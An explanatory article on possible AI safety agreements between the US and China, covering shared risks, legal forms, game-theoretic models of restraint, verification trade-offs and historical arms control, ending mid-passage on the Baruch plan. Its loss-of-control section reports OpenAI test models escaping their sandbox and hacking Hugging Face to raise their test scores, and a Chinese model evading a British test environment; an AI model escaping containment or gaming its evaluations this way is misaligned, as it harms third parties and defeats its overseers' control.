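# AI safety agreements between democracies and China: banned uses, shared testing and the technological lead

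## The shared dangers and the kinds of agreement

An AI safety agreement between democracies and China commits rival governments to reducing the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence while they continue competing to build it. The United States and China, which lead that competition, held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in 2024. In September 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to start a new dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Neither step limits what either country may build. The White House now uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, while other writers mostly reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability.

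How much further the two governments could go depends partly on the danger, because some dangers threaten both countries and others are things they might do to each other. It also depends on the agreement's legal form, since a hotline needs far less trust than a treaty.

### The parties and the basic terms

The American and Chinese governments would be the main signatories. Allied democracies matter because firms in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make chips or chipmaking machines, and Britain has a state institute that tests AI models, including Chinese ones. The Trump administration has also worked through the G7, a group of seven large democratic economies. At its June 2026 meeting, US officials and the heads of leading AI companies discussed an American-led effort to coordinate global AI standards, as Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks"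 with China, Bessent says*. China is not a member of the G7, and Chinese officials want a broader forum. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun argued in September that no country or company could find solutions alone and supported giving the United Nations the main role, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

Governments would sign an agreement, but the companies that build the models would do most of the work of complying with it. The two countries oversee these companies differently. In the United States, government reviews of new models are voluntary, though the administration reserves the right to step in, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Brown (2026) for *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*. Chinese regulators are building a system of developer obligations, state-backed standards and security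 assessments, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. An American president would need the power to require a test before promising Beijing that every US lab would run it.

Most proposals concern frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached so far. That definition moves every few months, so lawmakers who need a fixed line usually draw it in compute, the processing power that goes into training or running a model. Engineers count compute in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb for training is

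$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) in use for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens give about $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations. That is just over the line of $10^{26}$ that California's legislators chose in 2025 for their frontier AI law, SB 53. Such a line ages, because developers keep learning to get the same capability out of fewer operations.

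An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Its developer cannot recall it, and users can remove its safeguards. Bessent complained to Brown of Chinese models that are "80%, 90% as powerful, without guardrails", available anywhere in the world. Chinese developers have tended to release their weights, while Anthropic and OpenAI do not release those of their strongest models. A rule about releasing weights would therefore affect Chinese firms more, and a rule about closed frontier training would affect American firms more. Open weights also have defensive uses, because a security team can inspect and adapt its model.

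### Four kinds of danger

The first shared danger is misuse by non-state groups, such as terrorists seeking help with a pathogen or criminals automating break-ins. Both governments have reason to prevent this, whoever made the model. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, argues that a model from San Francisco or Shenzhen can do catastrophic harm anywhere, and that neither government can contain the misuse alone. Their common interest is probably stronger for biological attacks than for hacking, because an epidemic can spread beyond its intended targets, while governments keep hacking tools and sometimes tolerate criminals who trouble a rival.

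Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop. A limited version happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could exploit vulnerable software. The models broke out of their isolated test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for material that would raise their test scores, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). The immediate consequences were small, but OpenAI later called the episode a "warning shot", as Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*.

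The incident matters to two rival states mainly because it took time to identify the source of the attack. Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew whose software had attacked it, and OpenAI did not notice the suspicious activity until about a week after the break-in began. If the target had been a Chinese power company, its engineers would have seen a fast, automated intrusion coming from American networks, and officials in Beijing might reasonably have suspected the US government for several days. The same could happen in the other direction. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got past the controls of a British government test environment in August, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

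A third danger is military accident and escalation. Armed forces are putting AI into weapons and the systems that advise commanders, which shortens the time for decisions. A false reading could then start or widen a fight that neither government chose and that would hurt both. Still, militaries would give up more by holding back here than they would with terrorism, because they want these systems for the same speed that makes them risky.

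The fourth danger is that one state deliberately uses AI against the other, through cyberattacks, propaganda, better weapons, or an economic advantage large enough to dictate terms. In these cases, one government wants to do what the other fears. If Chinese engineers make their models harder for terrorists to misuse, Americans are safer and China has given up little. If China stopped using AI to break into American networks, Americans would be safer too, but China would lose something its planners value and could not easily tell whether the United States had also stopped. Agreement is therefore harder to reach on deliberate use than on the first three dangers, though rivals have sometimes limited weapons they meant for each other.

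The reported agenda of the May 2026 summit in Beijing fits this classification. According to The Wire China, American media named three AI topics for discussion: unexpected behaviour of AI systems, autonomous weapons, and misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors. Neither government confirmed the list.

These categories overlap, however. A model that finds software flaws for a bank to repair can also find them for a spy agency. Two governments that exchange information on preventing misuse will therefore learn something about each other's offensive abilities. Singer wants the two sides to discuss how to organise red teams, which deliberately provoke a model into misbehaving, but to withhold specialist knowledge in fields such as biology and the methods each side uses to prompt models into disclosing sensitive data.

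### How the two governments describe the risk

At the White House on 24 September, Xi told Trump in general terms that China and the United States compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate, according to Global Times' *Xi says China, US have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). He said they should work together against misuse and keep the technology under human control. Human control was already an official theme in China. In September 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversaw a safety framework whose drafters did not rule out that a future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself and compete with humans for control.

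The starkest Chinese wording appeared in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, two months after Xi's visit to Washington. 青原 (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. 青原 adds that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", and that this could threaten human survival. The essay also covers criminals who used AI in automated attacks on city water and power systems in 2026, and military algorithms whose misjudgements could rapidly escalate a conflict. 青原 concludes that no country's own controls are enough.

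Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, calls the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet, as jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence*. The same post cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's view rather than a change of policy, and that it doesn't call for a slowdown. The essay's practical advice is also milder than its diagnosis. 青原 would begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, to build trust. 青原 argues that "certain countries" have damaged trust with export controls and exclusive clubs, making it hard to advance cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. A reader in Washington could conclude that the essay accepts the gravest risk but also gives a reason to delay dealing with it.

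Trump's position has been less clear. Two days after his September talks with Xi, he likened fears of AI catastrophe to "hoaxes" and rejected cooperation with China on the technology because the United States was ahead. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). On 20 November, the day after he met Xi again in Shenzhen, he announced that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails". jacquesthibs observes that China's record of the meeting is short and gives little more detail.

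Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, has shifted his emphasis. In June he named China getting ahead as America's "biggest risk" on AI, as Seth (2026) reports in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. By October he had told Brown that his conversations with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng covered uncontrolled AI agents and non-state groups with cyber or biological aims. Asked about AI executives who feared losing control of their models, he said "they should slow down". In a November speech, he argued that the governments should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding, but should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

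Officials on both sides now publicly name misuse and loss of control as dangers, but they may fear other things more. In a September essay, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, put deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" first and cyber threats second, and did not mention human extinction, as Thorbecke notes in *AI armageddon looks different from China*. Chen also singled out advanced American models as a threat to China's critical information infrastructure. His fears, like Bessent's in June, are largely about the other country. Brian Tse, who heads the safety research group Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently. That seems right, and the difference in ranking makes negotiation difficult. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University described the difficulty in ABC News' *Is the world safer from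 AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), saying that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but have also said AI is valuable for global competition.

### From technical exchange to treaty

The least demanding way for governments to address these dangers together is a technical exchange, in which scientists and officials compare methods, such as how to test a model before release. An exchange is not binding, but the right people need permission to meet and a clear rule about what they must not reveal. Bessent said in November that he expected the new dialogue to include such an exchange.

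A confidence-building measure, such as a notification or a hotline, lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting arms. The parties commit to a procedure in which one office tells another when a certain kind of event happens. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on is one such measure. It needs staff who answer and a definition of an incident, which is hard to write. California and New York already require large AI companies to disclose critical safety incidents, but only those that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Booth points out that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face break-in. If diplomats adopted that threshold, neither government would have to report a similar break-in, which is the kind of event the channel is meant for.

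In a political statement, leaders jointly declare what they will or will not do. In November 2024, for example, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A statement needs only the leaders' consent, so it can be made quickly. It creates no legal obligation, so a successor can drop it. Only the embarrassment of being caught deters a government from breaking it, and that deterrent is weak where nobody can check what the government is doing.

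An executive agreement binds the United States under international law, although the president concludes it without the Senate procedure for treaties. Its domestic basis is either the president's own constitutional powers or the authority of Congress, which can approve it by ordinary majorities in both houses. The 1979 US-China agreement on science and technology, which the two governments renewed in December 2024, is of this type. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 bars commitments that would reduce or limit American armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", except by treaty or with further legislation. Without either, the act would probably still allow a deal on sharing test results, but probably not a cap on military AI. Lawyers could dispute whether it allows a limit on training civilian models that the Pentagon also uses.

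The most formal kind of agreement is a ratified treaty. Article II of the US Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, or 67 if all 100 vote. No party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so any AI treaty with China would need substantial support from both parties. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress formally decides on ratification, but in practice the Communist Party's leaders make the decision beforehand. Chinese negotiators would therefore have to consider that the Senate might reject a treaty the United States had signed, as it did with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999.

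A treaty lasts longer than a statement because it is harder to enter and to leave. But arms treaties commonly let a party withdraw after some months' notice, and American presidents have done so without asking the Senate. Ratification also might not bind OpenAI or Anthropic, because many treaties take effect inside the United States only once Congress passes a law to carry them out. For an AI treaty, that law would have to require companies to accept reviews that are now voluntary.

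## Why rivals accept limits and why they often refuse

An agreement in any legal form lasts only while each government expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. Two rivals may both prefer that neither races, yet race anyway because neither wants to be the only one holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

### A worked example

Suppose two countries can each restrain their most dangerous AI work or race ahead with it. The table gives one country's payoff. The numbers are invented for illustration.

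| | Other country restrains | Other country races |
|---|---|---|
| This country restrains | 3 | 0 |
| This country races | 4 | 1 |

Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the other shows restraint, racing yields 4 instead of 3, and if the other races, it yields 1 instead of 0. So both race and get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by showing restraint.

Now suppose they agree to restrain, and each has some means of watching the other. With probability $p$, the other country catches a cheater in time, meaning early enough to start racing itself before the cheater has won. The cheater's payoff then falls to 1. On average, cheating is worth

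$$4(1-p) + 1 \cdot p = 4 - 3p$$

and restraint is worth 3, so cheating doesn't pay once $p$ is at least 1/3. That is a fairly lenient standard, since each side could miss two violations in three and still deter the other.

The
 probability of detection, $p$, needed to deter cheating rises quickly with the prize. If winning alone is worth 10, cheating yields $10 - 9p$, and restraint holds only when $p$ is at least 7/9, or about 78%. For a prize of $T$, the threshold is $(T-3)/(T-1)$, which approaches 1 as $T$ grows. If both governments believe that the winner takes everything, almost any gap in monitoring would undo the deal.

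Danger works in the other direction. Put the prize back to 4, and suppose that racing carries a 40% chance of a disaster that costs the racer 5. The expected loss is 2, so racing alone is now worth 2, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint. The agreement enforces itself, and nobody has to inspect anything. (With a prize of 10, the same danger would leave racing alone worth 8, so inspectors would still have work to do.)

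If the disaster hits both countries, as a serious loss of control probably would, a country that holds back while the other races gets −2 instead of 0. If the overall chance of disaster stays at 40%, two racers get −1 each. Each country still does best to hold back if the other does, but it now does best to race if the other races. A government that fully accepts the danger may therefore race anyway if it expects its rival to. Credible reassurance that the rival will hold back can then change its decision, whereas in the original dilemma it changes nothing.

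### The size of the prize and of the danger

The same two countries can therefore need near-perfect monitoring or none, depending on what their leaders believe. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a similar result with a formal model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. In the model, each country chooses a baseline pace or a faster one that gives less weight to reducing risk, and exactly one country reaches AGI first. Both tend to hurry when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk of hurrying. If the risk seems larger than the benefit, they may still hurry, but cooperation becomes more stable.

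Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts more pessimistically. In his single-round game between the United States and China, mutual cooperation yields the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Adding decisive new weapons, pre-emptive strikes or repeated rounds makes things worse. The effect of repetition is a little surprising, because repetition often helps cooperation in textbook games. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds accumulating dangers, such as misuse and misaligned AI.

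Neither model can show how big the prize is, and people who study the question disagree a great deal. An essay in Lawfare that criticises the race says its participants believe the winner will "rule the world". The political scientist James Fearon doubts this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that a country that can still destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's drones are. He also doubts that AGI could make a disarming nuclear strike reliable, because the attacker could never test it realistically and the defender could add decoys or other means of delivery. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) describes the competition as a marathon to spread AI through the economy, with no single finish line. If that is right, a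 few months of secret racing would gain much less, and a lower $p$ would be enough to deter it.

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that fear of a rival's coming breakthrough could motivate an attack even if the breakthrough is impossible. He advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential. He concedes, though, that Washington has little influence over how that potential is described compared with companies that want to attract investment.

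Beliefs about the danger differ too, as Trump's talk of hoaxes and the alarm in the *Qiushi* essay show. Restraint is self-enforcing only if both governments see the danger. If only one does, it still has to monitor the other.

A country that is ahead may also refuse agreements that only require advance notice. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a deal in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance without capping them. He thinks it plausible if neither side can be sure that a lead will last. But a leader that expects a lasting monopoly would lose by giving notice, and its rival's enthusiasm for the deal would not reassure it.

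### What inspection gives away

Adding inspectors can raise $p$, but it can also give away military secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of secret cheating can't by itself explain why states so seldom limit their arms, since any state can prove it is keeping a deal by giving the other side enough access. They point instead to what else that access reveals, such as where weapons are, how well they work and how to attack them. Monitoring has to show enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the watching state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

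In their model, one state could arm in secret while another watches. The first state has no reason to cheat secretly when

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda\,(W - V) - k$$

Here $\lambda$ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and $\tau$ is the chance that the other state notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. $S$ is the total the deal saves the two states, $W$ is what the cheater could expect from a conflict once armed, and $V$ is what it would get if the deal collapsed. $k$ is the cost of arming, and $\delta$ is the weight that states put on the next round. The left side is what the cheater could lose, and the right side is what it could gain.

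More access raises $\tau$, but it also raises what the watching state could gain by attacking or building its own weapons. So $\tau$ must be high enough to keep the watched state from cheating and low enough to keep the watching state from cheating. If no value of $\tau$ meets both conditions, no deal is possible.

Coe and Vaynman show that without the ceiling on how much each side can safely reveal, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting the cheating was. The payoff example works the same way, since a cheater gets 1 at $p = 1$ whatever the prize. A large prize therefore blocks agreement only in combination with that ceiling. But states in the model can compensate each other with concessions on whatever they are disputing, and it is hard to think what Beijing could offer an American president who expected permanent supremacy from AI.

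Iraq is their most striking case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. To confirm the suspension, the United States would have needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that concealed the programmes. But that office also protected Saddam's life, Washington was trying to get him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the visits, senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

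Between the world wars, naval powers agreed to limit battleships. Spies could check compliance because shipyards built battleships in the open over several years. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors. The British government resisted inspectors partly because they would have revealed to France, which relied on a British guarantee, how low Britain's military stocks had fallen.

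In the 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for medium-range missiles, but then found it couldn't accept them at its own sites. The two superpowers settled for more limited inspections that both militaries could accept. At one missile plant, for example, a sensor could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of all military spending over two centuries. Three settings is a small sample, but they differ so much in period and weaponry that the trade-off can't be peculiar to nuclear weapons. They also suggest what might ease the trade-off. A neutral inspectorate could report only whether a state had complied, provided that both sides trusted it and neither had infiltrated it. Better satellites or sensors can replace inspectors. Open societies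 are easier to watch from outside, so a deal should be easier between two open rivals than between an open one and a closed one, such as the United States and China.

### Technology with civilian uses

The trade-off is much harsher for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception* that nearly all military technology has civilian uses, including technology that states have managed to limit. They argue that two features matter. One is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which depends on the technology's physical appearance, how engineers develop it, how armed forces deploy it and how fast someone could convert a civilian version. The other is how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian versions look alike, and if the technology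 is also widespread, a close look exposes much more than what they came to check.

Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 weapon technologies this way. Some changed category over time, which produced 29 episodes.

| | Few, specialised uses | Spread through the forces and the economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970 | Modest prospects: warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles |
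| **Hard to tell apart** | Modest prospects: nuclear fuel production, chemical weapons | Worst prospects: cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology, satellites since 1970 |

They call the worst category the "dead zone". Its five episodes produced only one agreement, the ban on biological weapons, which has serious verification problems.

Nuclear technology shows why states sometimes tolerate close inspection. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so outsiders can't tell its purpose without going in. But nuclear plants are separate from most other industry, so an inspector inside one learns little about tanks or aircraft. In the 1960s, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they also saw that inspections could assure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

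Anti-satellite weapons, by contrast, became harder to limit. By the 1970s, a spacecraft able to dock with a satellite and repair it could also sabotage it, and satellites supported both ordinary military operations and commerce. American and Soviet negotiators tried three times to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might in principle establish a spacecraft's purpose, but that the information they disclosed could create an unacceptable risk.

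Choices made for other reasons can also change a technology's category. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964 but succeeded in the early 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellite surveillance. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on the missiles' move into hardened silos, while civilian space rockets stayed on open launch pads. Both changes probably helped.

### Applying both tests to AI

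Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall deep in the dead zone. A model that plans commercial deliveries can also plan military supply lines, and any differences between the civilian and military versions may be hidden in software that no owner wants to show. In their 2025 chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they reject an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, because checking a general-purpose model would probably mean disclosing its algorithms and training data. They propose instead an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for instance by running it on separate hardware. Another option is to limit behaviour rather than capability, but governments can then respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

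The historical evidence applies less neatly to AI than this implies. Vaynman and Volpe describe AI as a technology that merely improves other weapons. They left such technologies out of their data, partly because states had seen little benefit in restraining them. Their reasoning may still hold for AI, but the 29 episodes don't test this directly.

The tests also give different results for different rules. Telling military from civilian use matters when a rule forbids one and permits the other, but much less when it covers every training run above a certain size, whatever the model is for. Coe and Vaynman mention a parallel from the 1920s and 1930s. The great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. That would have been easier to check than a ban on tanks, but far too costly for their economies. A general cap on training would have some of the same drawback. A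 duty to test large models before release would cost less and would also apply whatever their purpose.

Large training runs are also hard to hide. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher and contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that advanced chips come from a few extremely expensive factories, so outsiders can estimate roughly how much compute a country has. But they can't easily see who controls it, and he doubts that signals visible from outside would be enough to show whether a data centre is doing civilian or military work.

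Daley considers frontier compute harder to monitor than missile silos, which satellites can count, but easier than fermenters, which might be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Observers can see the power and cooling that a cluster of chips needs, but the same cluster may serve both commercial customers and intelligence agencies. An inspector checking only the size of a training run could also learn how fast the country can mobilise its compute and how a leading laboratory organises its work.

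Researchers disagree about how far engineering can remove this difficulty. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think that states could eventually confirm compliance while keeping models, data and code confidential, though many of the necessary tools don't exist yet or still need stress-testing. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues more confidently for simple methods, on the grounds that a large unapproved training run would be very hard to hide from inspectors who worked beside laboratory staff, questioned them and examined the hardware. That is probably true, but such inspectors would also see most of what a rival laboratory would like to steal.

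Daley adds that progress in AI can make inspection less acceptable. Better analysis extracts more evidence of cheating from limited data, but also more secrets. The inspected state may therefore share less data, because an adversary might infer more from stored records years later. Less data leaves more doubt, so the other side asks for more access. Narrow INF-style inspection, in which a device checks one fact and reveals nothing else, looks like the best solution, but Daley considers it unproven against a determined state.

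### Factions, unknown payoffs and companies

The payoff table and Abraham and colleagues' model both treat each country as a single actor, but people within a government want different things. Coe and Vaynman recount that Soviet leaders dropped their opposition to missile inspections after concluding that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. In 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three nuclear test inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not findings from seismology. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise treat every conceivable evasion as proof that the agreement is impossible to verify.

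Domestic politics can also help rivals accept limits. Vaynman's 2026 book, as summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that uncertainty from a leadership change or social unrest can make arms control possible. The table omits this effect because its payoffs stay the same whoever is in office.

Nobody knows the payoffs either. The 40% chance of disaster in the example is made up, and there is no agreed estimate to replace it. Neither government knows what the other truly believes, since a leader who privately fears losing control of AI may play down that fear to get better terms. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* credits Thomas Schelling with identifying the underlying tension between the gains that rivals share and each one's wish for the best position. With so much unknown, the calculation can't predict whether Washington and Beijing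 will agree, but it can help show what a sceptic disputes, such as the size of the prize, the danger or the chance of catching a cheat.

Companies further complicate agreements because they compete within each country as well as across the Pacific. Baker and colleagues list leading AI developers that spent less on safety than they had promised or rushed out products. They also describe American and Chinese lawmakers backing away from stricter rules for fear of falling behind. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that frontier laboratories can alter global security faster than states can write regulations. A government might sign an agreement in good faith and then discover that one of its companies had broken it. The other government would have trouble telling this from cheating by the state.

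Each signatory would therefore have to police its own developers, and American sceptics expect only the United States to do so. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that courts would make American firms mostly obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese firms did not. It adds that China, being behind, would gain by slowing everyone else while it tried to speed up. In the terms of the example, China would have a high $p$ for catching American cheating, because the United States has a free press and independent courts, while the United States would have a low $p$ for catching Chinese cheating. This is a strong reason to refuse a deal that rests on trust, but a weaker reason to refuse one with inspections, which would raise America's chance of catching a violation more than China's.

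## What earlier arms agreements achieved between rivals

The sceptics' fear that only one side would comply has some historical basis, because the Soviet Union broke one major arms agreement on an enormous scale. But it kept others fairly well, as did the United States. None of these agreements ended the rivalry, and several left most of it in place.

### Limits that left the competition running

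After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships faster than they wanted to pay for. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, half of them unfinished. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, he also proposed a ten-year halt to construction and a fixed ratio of 10:10:6 between the American, British and Japanese fleets, at a time when the American and Japanese navies each saw the other as its most likely enemy. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of these warships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each.

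Japan's admirals had wanted 70% of the American tonnage. They reckoned that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack needed about one and a half times the defender's strength. The American fleet would fall just short of that if Japan had 70% (10/7, or 1.43 times Japan's strength) but exceed it if Japan had 60% (10/6, or 1.67 times). American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams and knew that Tokyo would accept 60%. In exchange, the United States and Britain promised not to add fortifications in places such as the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, so an attacking American fleet would have had poor bases. Japan's chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, also understood that his country would lose an unrestricted building race against a much larger economy.

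The treaty had no inspectors. Governments told one another the dimensions of each new ship, and spies and naval attachés could check the rest. This was enough to count battleships, but the rivals began competing in cruisers, which the treaty limited to 10,000 tons each but not in number. A conference in 1927 failed to agree on a limit to their number, but another in 1930 largely succeeded. Size was harder to check than number. When the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* put into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, the British discovered that it was well over the limit.

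The ratio gave the United States a legal lead over Japan but not an actual lead in every class of ship, because until the mid-1930s Congress paid for much less than the treaties allowed while Japan built close to its limits. Meanwhile, Japanese officers who found the ratio humiliating gained control of naval policy. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in December 1934 and walked out of talks in London in January 1936, when the other powers refused it equality. "So now for a naval race!" wrote the Los Angeles Times. The historian Stephen Pelz, cited by the U.S. Naval Institute, later judged that this failure began the race that culminated at Pearl Harbor.

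An AI version might fix a ratio of compute between the two countries, but a ratio of chips would soon be a poor measure of relative capability, because AI chips age within a few years and algorithms keep improving. A battleship, by contrast, served for 20 years, and its tonnage was a tolerable measure of its strength. Chinese leaders would also have to sign a document that ranked their country second and defend it at home, which Japan's leaders managed for about twelve years.

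In May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow that limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces. The SALT I interim agreement froze the number of land- and submarine-based launchers for long-range missiles at about 1,700 American and 2,350 Soviet. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country only two sites (later one) for shooting down incoming missiles, with at most 100 interceptors at each. Limiting defences was meant to remove a reason to add missiles, since a country facing a strong defence would build more to overwhelm it.

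The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to check each other's compliance. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recounts that the Soviets rejected inspectors because they feared espionage. Both sides promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide what the satellites were meant to observe. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not permit one. This showed that satellites could detect a violation as large as a radar station, but the Soviet government admitted the violation only in 1989, after years of argument.

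The freeze favoured the Soviet Union in launchers, but it didn't count bombers or warheads, where the United States had the advantage. American engineers had learned to put several warheads on one missile, each with its own target. A new land-based missile carried three, and a new submarine missile about ten. Both countries observed the cap on launchers, but the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s, and the Soviet number later rose too. The interim agreement expired in 1977, although both governments kept to its limits for some years afterwards. The ABM Treaty lasted until 2002, when George W. Bush withdrew to build missile defences.

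This is probably the closest parallel with AI. Training compute is relatively easy to count, as launchers were, and a cap would push developers towards whatever it left out, such as better algorithms or more computation when a model is answering questions. The parallel is weaker for verification, since satellites can't see what a data centre is computing.

Nixon signed SALT I less than three weeks after he had ordered the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. That timing is evidence against the old complaint that rivals can limit arms only when they get on well enough not to need to. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* answers the same complaint by arguing that the pursuit of restraint can itself improve relations.

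### The embargo that ran alongside

From 1950 to 1994, before, during and after these talks, the United States and its allies also ran an embargo through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Its members, eventually 17, agreed on lists of restricted weapons, nuclear goods and civilian technology with military uses, such as computers and precision machine tools. Exceptions for the Soviet bloc needed unanimous consent. CoCom had no treaty basis and no power to impose penalties, so each government had to police its own exporters. Members restricted exports to China more tightly than exports to the Soviet Union in the 1950s, but less tightly in the 1980s, when Washington wanted Chinese help against Moscow.

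Some companies evaded the CoCom embargo. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviets with computer-controlled equipment for milling submarine propellers, which American officials blamed for making Soviet submarines quieter. Soviet computing still fell years behind. It is hard to tell how much CoCom contributed to this, because Soviet planners had also chosen to copy IBM's machines, and Soviet factories had little reason to innovate.

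Moscow resented CoCom, the Western embargo on strategic exports to the Soviet bloc, but signed arms agreements anyway. That makes CoCom the natural precedent for combining export controls with an AI agreement, although the embargo and the arms agreements mostly concerned different things. The Soviet Union already had the missiles that SALT I limited and could make more without Western parts. An AI agreement, by contrast, would most likely count advanced chips, which Washington withholds from China. Beijing could reasonably object to opening its data centres so that Americans can count chips they refuse to sell it.

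CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994 because the bloc it was aimed at no longer existed. Its looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and decides by consensus. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) mentions accusations that Russia has used this rule to block updates to the control lists. Admitting a rival to an export control group can apparently let that rival stall the group's work, though Western governments now coordinate many of their controls outside Wassenaar.

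### Agreements that turned on inspection

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons was also the most ambitious. In June 1946, when the United States had fewer than a dozen atomic bombs and no other country had any, the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world, starting with uranium mines. The authority would inspect freely, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

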